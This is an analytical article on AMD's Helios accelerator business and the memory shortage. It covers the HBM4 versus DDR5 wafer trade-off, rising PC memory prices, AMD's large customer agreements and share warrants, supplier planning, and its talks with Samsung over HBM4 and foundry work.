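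An order from the cloud company Vultr is more useful because it has a price. The American server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) announced on 30 September that Vultr had ordered $1.2 billion of Helios systems. It was HPE's first Helios order, and it also covers networking equipment and software, according to Burke (2026) in *HPE Forecasts Data Center Networking Bonanza*. At $5 million per rack, $1.2 billion would buy at most 240 racks, and probably fewer because some of it pays for the networking equipment and software. An order of 240 racks would need about 207,000 stacks of HBM4, and Vultr is much smaller than Microsoft or Meta.

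It isn't clear when those racks will arrive. Vultr planned to begin customer deployments in the fourth quarter of 2026 and was offering reserved capacity through 2028, according to Converge Digest's *Vultr Expands AI Cloud with AMD Helios*. HPE had scheduled the worldwide launch of its Helios racks for 2026, but EconoTimes reported on 2 December that HPE had given no timetable for shipping Vultr's order or recording the revenue. December deliveries were therefore still possible but unconfirmed.

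## Why PC memory is short at the same time

Memory makers produce HBM and DDR5 in the same factories from the same kind of silicon wafer, but a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5. When they move wafers to HBM, the rest of the market loses about three gigabytes of DDR5 for every gigabyte that AI accelerators gain. PC makers also compete for DDR5 with makers of ordinary servers, which have sold faster since AI agents became common.

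### The trade ratio

The trade ratio is the number of bits of DDR5 a factory gives up to make one bit of HBM. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at 3 to 1 in December 2025. Manish Bhatia, who heads Micron's global operations, told investors in May 2026 that HBM needed more than three times the wafer capacity per bit, according to Otto (2026) in *Micron*.

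The latest figure comes from the Hot Chips conference on 23 August 2026, where Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni said HBM took roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. He was comparing DDR5 with HBM3E, not the HBM4 in Helios. Micron has repeatedly said the ratio grows with every generation, so it should be above three for HBM4, but the company hasn't given a number.

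Most of HBM's extra area goes toward making it faster. A DRAM chip is divided into banks, sections that can each handle a request independently. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, while a DDR5 chip has 32. Running so many at once takes more wiring for data and power, and the vertical connections through the stack also take up space that can't store data. One HBM3E chip can deliver 256 GB per second, compared with about 8 GB per second for a DDR5 chip. Sreeramaneni said Micron could close the gap in area only by giving up performance, which it won't do.

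HBM is also slower to make. In *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory* (Cutress, 2026), Praveen Vaidyanathan, who manages Micron's memory products for cloud companies, said that each generation had a more complex manufacturing process and a longer production cycle. Stacking adds losses because one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack. Micron hasn't explained whether its ratio includes these losses.

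Because of the trade ratio, HBM contributes more to the shortage than one would expect from its sales. If HBM makes up a fraction *x* of the bits a company produces, it uses 3*x* / (1 + 2*x*) of the wafers. At 5% of the bits, it uses about 14% of the wafers, and at 10% it uses 25%.

Bernstein estimates that HBM brought in about an eighth of Samsung's and SK hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. On that estimate, HBM would have used about 30% of their wafers if it sold at the same price per bit as their other memory, or about 18% if it sold at twice that price. Either share is large enough to hurt DDR5 buyers when the factories are full, but most wafers still went to other kinds of memory.

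HBM was less profitable than conventional DRAM before its prices rose for 2027, judging by a remark from Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra. On 30 September he said that sharply higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap in gross margin between the two, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. Higher HBM prices would narrow that gap only if HBM had the lower margin. Tom's Hardware puts the price of HBM at about five times that of DDR5 per bit, which would make HBM a much better use of a wafer, but that comparison is probably out of date.

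Micron had little freedom to switch back. By December 2025 it had agreed on price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026, and DDR5 prices rose most steeply after that.

### One Helios rack, counted in PCs

A Helios rack holds 31,104 GB of HBM4, as much memory as 972 PCs with 32 GB each. At a trade ratio of three to one, the wafers used to make that HBM4 could have supplied memory for 972 × 3 = 2,916 PCs. The rack can also hold up to 36 TB of DDR5, enough for over 1,100 more PCs, which brings the total to about 4,000.

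This estimate is rough. The true ratio for HBM4 is probably higher, and at four to one (a guess), the wafers used for the HBM4 alone could supply memory for nearly 3,900 PCs. Many PCs have only 16 GB, which would double the count. But a memory maker with spare wafers wouldn't use them all for PC memory, because server and phone makers want memory too.

Single orders for Helios barely affect the PC market. Vultr's order covers at most 240 racks. Their HBM4 uses wafers that could have made the memory for about 700,000 PCs, or about a third of one percent of the more than 200 million sold each year. To use up the memory for 20 million PCs, roughly a tenth of the market, AI companies would have to buy about 6,900 such racks, or half a million accelerators. Nvidia alone sells more accelerators than that in a year, though most of them carry less HBM than an MI455X. HBM can therefore plausibly account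 for a PC shortage of that size, but AMD has contributed little to it so far.

### Ordinary servers want the same DDR5

A server without accelerators uses the same DDR5 chips as a PC, so each gigabyte it uses is one fewer for PCs. AMD recommends 2,304 GB for a two-processor server that runs AI models, as much as 72 PCs with 32 GB each. A small file server needs 128 GB, as much as four such PCs.

Demand for these servers took the memory makers by surprise. Micron had expected the number of servers sold to grow by 10% in 2025, but that December it raised its forecast to the high teens. Vaidyanathan told Cutress that companies had spent heavily on accelerators and too little on the computers that support them, and then suddenly needed both. Much of this is due to AI agents, which keep general-purpose processors busy. Otto reports that Nvidia thought the market large enough to launch its own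 processor for agents, Vera, in May 2026.

Companies that buy servers have also accepted price increases that would drive away many PC buyers. According to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026), server makers raised prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts, and the cost of servers with a lot of memory tripled. Financial firms still paid, since a bank that expects to earn money from a server can justify a higher price. Someone with a five-year-old laptop can keep it for another year instead of replacing it.

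In the quarter that ended in early September 2026, Micron's mobile and client unit, which sells memory for phones and PCs, was the only one of the company's four units to ship less memory. It also had the highest operating margin, 88%, up from 29% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Micron's cloud unit, which sells memory to the largest data-centre customers, had a margin of 76%.

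By the autumn, PC and phone memory earned Micron more per dollar of sales than anything else it made. This counts against the common explanation that memory makers neglect PCs because PC memory earns them too little. A likelier reason for the lower shipments is that Micron had promised much of its output to data-centre customers, while some PC and phone makers had stopped buying at such prices. The results don't separate the two effects.

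### What PC buyers paid

The price of memory for home-built PCs roughly quadrupled between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026. Club386's *AMD says DDR5 RAM prices may need two years* tracked the price of one 32 GB Corsair kit, and Tom's Hardware gave prices for a typical kit of the same size and speed.

| Date | 32 GB of DDR5-6000 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Typical kit | $110–140 |
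| October 2025 | Corsair Vengeance RGB | about $100 |
| June 2026 | Corsair Vengeance RGB | about $440 |
| August 2026 | Typical kit | about $392 |

The lower price in August 2026 doesn't necessarily mean memory had become cheaper since June, because the Corsair kit has decorative lighting and may cost more than a typical kit. In August, 128 GB of DDR5 cost more than $3,399, over twice as much per gigabyte as the 32 GB kit.

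PC makers buy at contract prices, which rose later. Tom's Hardware reported that contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose another 58–63% in the second. Together those increases would triple the price in six months. That is hard to reconcile with DIGITIMES's finding that DDR5 prices had only doubled between the end of 2025 and early November, unless the two series cover different products or customers.

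HP told investors in February that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, up from 15–18% one quarter earlier. If no other component changed in price, memory became about two and a half to three times as expensive, and the PC cost 26–31% more to build. HP can absorb some of that increase or fit less memory, but it can't shield buyers from an increase this large for long.

The market researcher Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. The memory shortage may not explain the whole fall. Micron attributed strong PC sales in 2025 partly to Microsoft ending support for Windows 10, which gave many people a reason to replace their computers, and people who bought a new PC then don't need another in 2026. But Micron expected this demand to continue into 2026, and in December 2025 it warned only that memory might limit "some PC unit shipments", a much milder outlook than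 Gartner's later forecast.

### AMD's PC and gaming business

AMD can lose a Ryzen sale whenever a PC goes unbuilt for lack of affordable memory. The shortage affects graphics cards more directly because each card has its own memory, usually a type called GDDR, which memory makers also produce on DRAM wafers. Buyers of AMD's Radeon cards therefore pay for scarce memory in both the card and the PC. The hardware site Wccftech reported that AMD's next generation of gaming graphics chips, RDNA 5, had been delayed to late 2027 or early 2028 because of the shortage.

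AMD's client and gaming segment brought in $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD CTO Calls Weaker PC Demand Good News for Server Memory Supply*. Client and gaming revenue had fallen slightly since the last quarter of 2025, while data-centre revenue had grown by more than half.

Within the total, PC processor revenue grew 7% in a year, according to Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, while gaming revenue fell 40%, according to TechPowerUp. A year earlier, AMD's revenue was about $2.8 billion from PC processors and $1.3 billion from gaming. Applying those changes gives about $3.0 billion and $0.8 billion, which add up to close to the reported total, allowing for rounding.

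So AMD's PC revenue was still growing in a shrinking market, as Su had predicted in February. AMD may have taken customers from Intel, sold more expensive processors, or both. If its unit sales had fallen 10% with the market, its average price would have had to rise about 19% to produce that growth. PC makers may also have bought processors early to build machines before memory became more expensive, in which case some of the growth would otherwise have come in later quarters.

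Gaming revenue is a poor measure of the memory shortage. It includes the chips AMD makes for game consoles as well as Radeon cards, and sales normally fall as a console generation ages. Expensive memory also makes consoles harder to sell, but AMD's figures don't show how much of the 40% decline it caused.

AMD's one partial remedy is to sell processors that work with older memory. Many PC builders turned to DDR4, the standard before DDR5, as Khan (2026) reported in *AMD Warns DDR5 Prices Won't Return To Normal Until 2028*, and AMD brought back the Ryzen 7 5800X3D, a popular gaming processor that uses it. This helps people who already own DDR4 modules more than those who have to buy them, because DDR4 prices had also risen two- or threefold after memory makers moved much of their capacity to DDR5.

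### "More memory for server"

At a UBS investor conference in December, Papermaster said the "rising memory crisis" would reduce PC sales across AMD's whole range. AMD was forecasting a sequential decline and a fall in unit sales in 2027. Papermaster added that, given AMD's "fungibility", the decline "is going to free up more memory for server". Su had already told investors in November that the company was planning for lower PC shipments.

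TechPowerUp takes fungibility to mean that AMD can shift supply between PC and server products. AMD can do this with its processors because desktop Ryzen and Epyc chips have long shared the same small processor dies. When PC makers order less, AMD can put more of TSMC's output into Epyc.

AMD doesn't control where the memory goes, though. If PC makers order less DDR5, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron decide how to use the capacity. They will probably make more server memory, since server customers are still short of it. Some of that memory will go into servers with Intel or Nvidia processors.

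It also takes many unsold PCs to free the memory for one server. AMD recommends 1,152 GB for each Epyc processor in a server that runs AI models, as much memory as 36 PCs with 32 GB each. For a software development server, it recommends 256 GB per Epyc, as much as eight of those PCs. AMD could still gain from selling more server processors and fewer PC processors, because Epycs cost far more than Ryzens and unsold Intel PCs free memory too. It is most likely to gain from servers that need relatively little memory.

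Papermaster's remark angered PC enthusiasts. Allan (2026) took the headline *Corporate leadership is completely detached from the reality of consumers* from their reaction, and thought Papermaster could have been more considerate when consumers were facing such high prices. Others have made a more serious complaint, that AMD now puts data centres first and leaves PC buyers with what remains. TechRadar's *AMD CEO vows to 'substantially increase' chip supply in 2027* had already made that argument in October, the day after Su spoke in Taipei. It described her promise of more chips as a promise to data centres, and if anything bad news for people who wanted a Ryzen or a Radeon.

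Su has called AMD a "data center first" company, so the complaint is consistent with its priorities. Papermaster answered that AMD remained "very committed to the client market" and cited the 7% growth in revenue. That growth shows AMD still makes money from PCs, but it is weak evidence that ordinary buyers can afford them, especially if the revenue came from more expensive models.

A better defence of AMD than Papermaster's is that extra Ryzen processors would mostly sit in warehouses as long as PC makers can't get affordable memory, so sending that capacity to servers does PC buyers little harm. That argument doesn't work for AMD's accelerators, because the HBM in every Helios rack takes wafers that could have made DDR5 for thousands of PCs. Nvidia or another accelerator company would probably have bought much of that HBM if AMD hadn't, but AMD's growth still adds to the demand that keeps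 PC memory expensive.

### When prices might return to normal

David McAfee runs AMD's sales of PC products through retailers and distributors. Club386 reports that in June 2026 he told the Taiwanese site 4Gamers that DDR5 prices would take about two years to return to normal, which means the middle of 2028. He expected new factories at Samsung, Micron and the Chinese maker CXMT to restore the balance gradually. DIGITIMES's *消費端DDR5價漲達5倍 超微估漲勢持續至2028年* (2026) reports that he expected consumer supply to stay under pressure until 2028.

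Micron's building plans fit that date. In December 2025, it expected the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, a second Idaho factory by the end of 2028, and no supply from New York before 2030. Micron's executives have said that meaningful new supply may not arrive before 2028, according to Liang (2026) in *Micron*.

Others were more optimistic by the autumn. Acer's Jason Chen expected new Chinese supply to bring PC prices down by late 2027, and he accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their profits (Morales, 2026, *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears*). In November, TrendForce forecast that memory prices would stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). It had also found that Chinese cloud companies were cutting their memory orders for 2027, which weakened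 the outlook for prices (TechPowerUp, *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*).

Mehrotra disagrees with all of them. On Micron's September call, he said supply would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and that he could not see when it would catch up with demand.

Micron wants customers to sign long contracts at high prices, and Acer wants to pay less for memory, so each has a reason to favor its own forecast. TrendForce sells research to both sides, but it badly underestimated the price rises of late 2025. Its forecast is also closer to McAfee's than it first appears, because if prices only stabilize in 2027, PC buyers will keep paying several times the 2025 price for memory until prices start to fall in 2028.

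## How AMD plans supply with its suppliers and customers

AMD has to reserve factory capacity for 2027 and 2028 without knowing which of these price forecasts will be right. To reduce the guesswork, it plans with both its customers and its suppliers. Large customers tell AMD how many accelerators they expect to install, where and when. AMD then works out how many wafers, substrates, packaging slots and memory stacks those accelerators require, and asks its suppliers to set aside the capacity.

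### From a forecast to a list of parts

The cloud company Oracle was due to begin deploying an order of 50,000 MI450-series accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. If they are all MI455Xs in Helios racks, they would fill about 694 racks, and AMD would need 600,000 HBM4 stacks, 600,000 processor and connection chips, room for 50,000 units on TSMC's advanced packaging lines, and 12,500 Epyc processors. Several companies make these parts, and AMD needs them all at about the same time.

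Customers also have to prepare, because an accelerator is useless in a building without enough electricity. On AMD's earnings call on 3 November, an analyst asked whether customers would have the land and financing for roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD equipment planned for 2027. Su replied that "we have been planning for this ramp with our customers jointly" (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). She said AMD knew which data centres and locations the accelerators would go to.

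AMD (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that leading customers' forecasts had exceeded its initial expectations. In November, Su said customers had expanded their plans again over the previous three months and AMD had obtained more supply to match, according to an abridged translation of the call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Each time a customer asks for more, AMD has to go back to all its suppliers, and it can deliver only as much of the increase as the supplier with the least spare capacity can support.

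### The scarcest part sets the total

Suppose AMD has processor chips for 100 accelerators, substrates for 90 and HBM4 for 70 (all quantities and prices here are invented). It can finish 70 accelerators and has to store the remaining chips for 30 and substrates for 20. If the chips cost $10,000 per accelerator and the substrate $500, AMD has $310,000 tied up in parts it can't use yet.

Buying more processor chips would only add to the stock of unused ones. Enough HBM4 for another 20 accelerators would raise output to 90, and then substrates would become the limit. So a promise of more wafers from TSMC doesn't by itself mean more Helios racks.

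AMD's inventory stood at $11.5 billion at the end of the third quarter of 2026. Eastmoney attributes the increase mainly to preparations for data-centre demand and says the stockpiling will keep tying up cash. AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion at a gross margin of around 55%, which puts the cost of the products it expected to sell at about $7.7 billion. At that rate, the inventory would last about four and a half months.

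Much of that inventory is probably normal, because AMD expected revenue to grow 27% in one quarter and has to buy parts before selling the finished product. The total doesn't show how much of the inventory was held up by a missing part.

### Planning three to five years ahead

Su said in Taipei that AMD was now planning three to five years ahead, according to AsiaOne and the Taiwanese accounts of the same interview. In AsiaOne's version, she had just said that AMD needed more advanced wafer capacity because demand would be very high for several years.

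The claim that AMD used to plan only one to two years ahead is less well supported. The figure appears in Wedelek (2026), *AMD zapowiada zwiększenie podaży chipów w 2027 roku*, a short Polish news item that credits TechPowerUp. Wedelek writes that the time AMD needs to bring a product into production has lengthened from one or two years to three to five. Nothing else Su said supports this, and Wedelek probably misunderstood a remark about planning. Wedelek also reports that AMD has already spent more than $10 billion on Taiwanese suppliers, when AMD had only announced that it would invest the money.

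An earlier remark by Su makes the shorter horizon plausible. On AMD's November 2025 earnings call, she said AMD was "planning multiple quarters out" with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to make sure that power and supplies were available, according to the research firm Constellation Research. That fits one to two years better than three to five. But she was talking about one customer, whose agreement with AMD already covered several generations of chips. So AMD's planning horizon has very likely lengthened, but the starting point of one to two years is unconfirmed.

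By planning for 2029 or 2031, a buyer can influence what new factories suppliers build. In October 2026, a buyer planning only one year ahead could compete only for the output of existing production lines, much of which other buyers had reserved. Memory makers need that kind of longer notice. Lee Pei-ing, president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, told investors in October that memory companies mostly plan capacity around long-term contracts, SETN reported. Lee expected little extra supply soon.

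A plan for 2030 can't be very precise, so AMD will presumably place firm orders only for the nearer years and give suppliers a rough range for the later ones. Su didn't say how much of the three-to-five-year plan consists of orders that AMD must pay for.

### What the largest customers have agreed to buy

AMD has announced three very large agreements, all sized in gigawatts of electrical power drawn by the equipment. One gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. AI companies measure orders this way partly because electricity often limits how much equipment they can install. The number of accelerators per gigawatt changes with each generation.

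| Customer | Announced | Maximum size | First gigawatt | Financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 October 2025 | 6 GW | From the second half of 2026 | OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | 24 February 2026 | 6 GW | From the second half of 2026 | Meta can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | 22 July 2026 | 2 GW | From the first half of 2027 | AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

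The three add up to 14 gigawatts. At the 3 gigawatts a year that the analyst mentioned for 2027, AMD would need almost five years to deliver them, even if it had no other customers. Its other customers include Oracle and Microsoft. Microsoft made a similar agreement for Helios shortly before Anthropic did, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic to deploy AMD Helios in strategic pact* (2026).

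These sizes are all maximums. OpenAI calls its deal a "definitive agreement", and AMD (2026) uses the same term for Meta's, so the companies have signed contracts, not just statements of intent. But a contract for "up to" 6 gigawatts may oblige the customer to buy much less.

### How the share warrants work

OpenAI and Meta have a strong reason to buy the full amount. AMD gave each of them a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Each company could buy 160 million AMD shares at one cent per share, or $1.6 million in total. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* reported the share price for OpenAI, and Fortune's *Meta signs AI chips deal* (2026) reported it for Meta.

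The shares come in portions. In Meta's case, AMD set three kinds of condition:

- Meta earns the first portion when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and further portions as its purchases grow to 6 gigawatts.
- AMD's share price has to reach certain levels. The last portion requires $600, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Expands Meta AI Deal*.
- Before it can use the warrant, Meta has to achieve technical and commercial milestones, which AMD did not spell out.

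OpenAI's terms are very similar, and its last price target is also $600. Meta has until February 2031, according to ICT Business' *AMD signs major chip deal with Meta Platforms*.

The warrants have become far more valuable since AMD issued them. MarketWatch reported that AMD shares traded at around $644 on 7 October 2026, more than triple their price at the start of the year. At that price, 160 million shares are worth about $103 billion, compared with less than $35 billion in early January.

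Fortune put Meta's purchases at up to $100 billion over the whole agreement. If both numbers are right, AMD would give Meta shares worth about as much as all the equipment Meta buys. The deal isn't necessarily bad for AMD's shareholders, because the deals probably account for part of the rise in the share price. The purchases could also exceed Fortune's estimate, since MarketBeat reports that AMD expects "significant double-digit billions" of revenue per gigawatt. But the discount is very large, and it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. If OpenAI and Meta earned all their shares, they would own about a sixth of AMD between them.

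This cost is easy to miss in AMD's results. Eastmoney notes that the warrants cause large adjustments to AMD's profit under standard accounting rules but do not affect the adjusted profit that AMD emphasizes.

The warrants make a customer's forecast more believable, because a company that stops after 2 gigawatts gives up the shares it would have earned for the other 4. The warrants also give the customer a reason to care about AMD's memory supply, since an HBM4 shortage that delays AMD's shipments also delays the shares.

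Under their deal, AMD invests in Anthropic. AMD's announcement includes no warrant, so Anthropic can buy less without losing any AMD shares.

### The Taiwanese suppliers

Each of Su's October meetings in Taiwan covered a different part of AMD's supply plan. TSMC has to set aside wafers and packaging lines, Foxconn and Quanta need to know when AMD's accelerators will arrive, and Asus and Acer can tell AMD how many PCs they expect to sell.

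Su told investors to expect PC shipments across the market to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, and AMD was matching its deliveries to what PC makers actually sold, as Kovar reports. Otherwise, processors would pile up in the PC makers' warehouses, and AMD's orders would later fall more steeply than PC sales.

The $10 billion investment that AMD announced in May is mainly for packaging. TrendForce's *AMD’s Lisa Su Reportedly to Visit TSMC for 2nm Capacity* (2026) names three Taiwanese packaging companies, ASE, SPIL and PTI, that are working with AMD on EFB, a method that links neighbouring chips through small bridges. ASE and SPIL are developing a version on round wafers. AMD has already approved PTI's version, which uses larger rectangular panels. A panel can usually hold more packages than a wafer, which should make each package cheaper.

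AMD plans to use this packaging method for Venice, its newest generation of Epyc server processors. The MI455X uses TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging instead, so the investment helps Helios only indirectly, through the 18 Epyc processors in each rack. The investment should help ordinary servers more, since AMD was short of processors for them. None of the projects TrendForce describes produces memory. If HBM4 is the scarcest part of an accelerator, more packaging capacity won't raise AMD's accelerator output.

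In October, Su said AMD would invest more than the original $10 billion but gave no new total. The phrase "tens of billions" comes from MarketWatch's headline, where it is in quotation marks, but the article mentions only the $10 billion pledge from the spring. The phrase may be a mistranslation of 百億美元, the amount given in Taiwanese reports. This literally means "a hundred hundred-millions" of US dollars, or $10 billion, but is easy to misread as a vaguer and larger amount.

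Or Su may have meant everything AMD pays its suppliers. At the fourth-quarter rate, AMD's products cost it about $31 billion a year to make, so "tens of billions" would accurately describe that spending. Either way, the headline is not good evidence that AMD has promised to invest $20 billion or more in Taiwan.

### When buyers order too much

A shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a company needs 100 chips and expects its supplier to deliver only half of any order, so it orders 200. If other buyers do the same, the supplier receives orders for twice the real demand and may build factories to meet them. Once deliveries improve, the buyers cancel the extra orders or have to pay for them.

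Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, is the classic case. In 2000, components were scarce and telephone and internet companies were ordering more equipment than Cisco could deliver, so Cisco committed to buying large quantities of parts in advance. Some of its customers had placed the same order with several manufacturers to get equipment sooner. When the internet boom ended, orders collapsed, and in spring 2001 Cisco recorded a charge of about $2.25 billion for inventory it no longer expected to sell.

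AMD has better information than Cisco had. It deals with a few very large customers, and a customer is less likely to place a false order when the order is for a particular building with its own power supply. But these customers also buy from AMD's competitors. Tom's Hardware counts AMD as roughly the sixth source of chips for Anthropic, which also uses Nvidia, Amazon and Google hardware. If Anthropic needed less computing power than it expected, it could choose which supplier's deliveries to cut.

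Financing is another weak point, because a data centre can have a site and a grid connection and still lose its funding. The analyst in November asked about financing as well as land, and the answer Kovar quotes covers land, power and buildings but not financing.

Some signs in the second half of 2026 suggested that the boom might slow. The main index of American-listed chip stocks fell by about a third in August as investors doubted that such growth could last, although worldwide chip sales that month were 144% higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch. In November, the chairman of the Taiwanese memory-module maker Transcend expected memory prices to level off in the short term, DIGITIMES reported. Flat prices remove one reason to buy early, and exaggerated orders tend to come to light when that happens. However, neither the fall in chip stocks nor the price forecast is evidence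 that AMD's customers have ordered too much.

If AMD's customers cut back, AMD would probably take the first loss, because it must pay for its purchase commitments whether or not it can sell the accelerators. When it announced its agreements with Meta and Anthropic, AMD did not mention any minimum purchase, advance payment or cancellation fee that would pass the loss on to them. The contracts may well include such terms, since companies often keep them confidential, but investors can't count on it.

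Surplus HBM4 would be especially hard to use because AMD has no PC product that takes it. AMD could keep the stacks for MI455Xs it builds later, as long as customers still wanted that model.

AMD's lawyers seem to have become more concerned about both too little memory and too little demand. Each announcement lists things that could go wrong. In its July announcement about Anthropic, AMD named memory as an example of a component it might not get, and added the risk of failing to keep an efficient supply chain "as customer demand changes". Neither was in its February announcement about Meta. These lists cover almost everything, so the additions are only weak evidence of what AMD's managers expected.

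The warrants would protect AMD less in a slump than in a boom. If demand for AI equipment fell sharply, AMD's share price would probably fall too. With the price below $600, OpenAI and Meta could not earn the last portion of their shares however much they bought, and the portions they could still earn would be worth less. They would therefore have less reason to keep buying when AMD most needed their orders. AMD's stake in Anthropic would probably lose value at the same time.

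## AMD's talks with Samsung and SK hynix

Samsung is the main supplier of HBM4 for AMD's MI455X, and SK hynix probably supplies some as well. Lisa Su met the heads of both companies' memory businesses in Seoul on 7 October 2026, the day after she spoke in Taipei. By early November AMD had confirmed that it had long-term agreements with some memory makers, but apparently neither AMD nor Samsung had announced a signed HBM4 contract. Korean newspapers report that in return for its memory, Samsung hopes to get not only payment but also orders for its foundry, which makes processors designed by other companies.

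### The March memorandum

Su and Samsung's chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, signed a memorandum of understanding at Samsung's Pyeongtaek factory on 18 March 2026. The announcement from Samsung (2026) lists what the two companies intended to do:

- "align on primary HBM4 supply" for the MI455X, and on DRAM for Venice, AMD's newest Epyc processor
- work together on DDR5 suited to Venice and Helios
- "discuss opportunities for foundry partnership" for AMD's next generation of products

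The announcement gives no volumes, prices or delivery dates. It also leaves out who would buy the DDR5, which matters because AMD's customers usually buy it themselves. The version from AMD (2026) adds the usual warning to investors that the plans may not work out.

Korean reports, including Herald Economy's, call Samsung AMD's "priority" supplier, while the English announcement uses the word "primary". "Priority" suggests that Samsung gets the first chance to sell, and "primary" suggests that it sells the largest share. Neither word excludes other makers. Samsung also calls itself AMD's primary partner for the HBM3E in the MI350X and MI355X, though Micron supplied HBM3E for that generation too.

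### Has AMD signed a contract?

In July, while Su was in San Francisco to launch Helios, reporters asked her about buying HBM4 from Samsung. She said AMD was "almost there", according to a Korean report cited in *AMD Turns to Samsung for HBM4 Memory* (Zafar, 2026). Samsung's executives said only that they had an important meeting with AMD coming up. DIGITIMES also described the contract as close to completion. Zafar writes in the first sentence that AMD had already signed, but the rest of the article contradicts this.

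The best evidence that AMD has signed since then comes from two earnings calls. On 29 October Samsung said it had finished negotiating its HBM supply for 2027, according to iNews24's *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정* (2026). It had completed multi-year contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. Asked about rising HBM costs on 3 November, AMD said it had long-term agreements with some memory suppliers, which it didn't name. iNews24 had to infer from Su's meetings in the spring that Samsung was the largest, so there had probably been no public announcement by then.

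The inference is very likely right. If Samsung has settled all its HBM sales for 2027 and none are to AMD, then AMD will get no HBM that year from its main HBM4 supplier. That would be hard to reconcile with AMD's promise of many more chips in 2027.

The agreements probably don't completely fix the prices AMD pays, since AMD said on the same call that it was discussing with large cloud companies and other customers how to share the increase in costs.

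Shaik (2026), in *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*, reported an even tighter market, in which Samsung had five-year contracts by 20 October for all of its HBM and 70% of its general-purpose DRAM. Samsung's statement nine days later supports the HBM claim only for 2027. If the five-year figure is right, a buyer who hasn't signed by now will have trouble getting HBM from Samsung before the 2030s.

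### The October meeting at Samsung

Su cut a planned two-day visit to South Korea to one day because of an urgent appointment in Washington, Herald Economy reported. She spent 3 hours and 16 minutes at Samsung's offices in Seoul, including dinner with Jun, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의[종합]*.

The guest list suggests that memory was the main subject. Kim Jae-june, who handles Samsung's HBM and server-memory customers, met Su in the lobby. Han Jin-man, who runs the foundry, reportedly missed the dinner. He was among the hosts when Su dined with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, in March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-yong Meets AMD CEO Lisa Su at Seungjiwon*. This evidence is weak, because Jun runs the whole chip division and can discuss foundry work without Han.

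AMD brought Jack Huynh, who runs its PC and graphics business, so the talks may have covered PC processors or graphics chips. But Huynh had also appeared with Su at an AMD event for gamers that afternoon and may have attended only for that reason.

Neither company announced an agreement afterwards. When reporters asked whether foundry work had progressed, Su said that AMD and Samsung had a very broad partnership, a reply also reported in IT之家's *AMD苏姿丰访韩，会见三星电子联席CEO全永铉* (2026). Before the meeting, she had told 권 and other reporters that AMD was still looking at opportunities with Samsung in several areas, including foundry work.

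### Memory in return for processor orders

In March, the Korean business newspaper Chosun Biz reported that Samsung might use HBM shipments as leverage to get part of AMD's advanced AI chip production, according to TrendForce's *AMD Secures Samsung HBM4 for MI455X* (2026). In October, Tom's Hardware cited a second Chosun Biz report that Samsung hopes to turn its "memory supply relationship with AMD" into foundry orders.

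Neither company has confirmed that the memory deal depends on foundry orders. The March announcement covers both memory and foundry work, but includes only a promise to discuss the foundry work, and Su has confirmed only that AMD is considering it. TrendForce described the foundry work as a "key condition" of the memory deal, which goes further than the published text.

Similar rumours in the past did not lead to deals. Su's October answer was much more open than her answer in 2023, when a reporter asked about an earlier story that AMD would order chips from Samsung. She replied by asking whether the reporter believed the Korean media, and then praised TSMC, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AMD CEO "Do You Trust Korean Media?"*.

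Samsung has good reason to want AMD's orders for its foundry, which appears to be losing money. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars whether or not it has enough orders. 권 and 황 report that 손인준, an analyst at the Korean broker Eugene Investment & Securities, expects the foundry to become profitable only in the fourth quarter of 2027. AMD would also be a prestigious customer because its processors are among the hardest to make.

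Ordering from Samsung would give AMD a second manufacturer. According to TrendForce, as of early 2026 TSMC made all of AMD's chips at "7 nanometres" and below, the more advanced manufacturing processes. AMD can't get enough of these chips, and it would be very exposed to a conflict over Taiwan. Even a small order might help AMD negotiate with TSMC. If Chosun Biz is right, AMD would also get more HBM4.

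In July, Samsung won a much larger contract from another memory customer, Broadcom. The contract, to make chips through 2030, is worth more than $200 billion, or about $40 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). The companies said it expanded their cooperation in memory and foundry work. Financial News' *Samsung’s unmatched strength in memory, foundry and packaging keeps winning new orders* (2026) attributes Samsung's recent success to offering memory, foundry and packaging services together.

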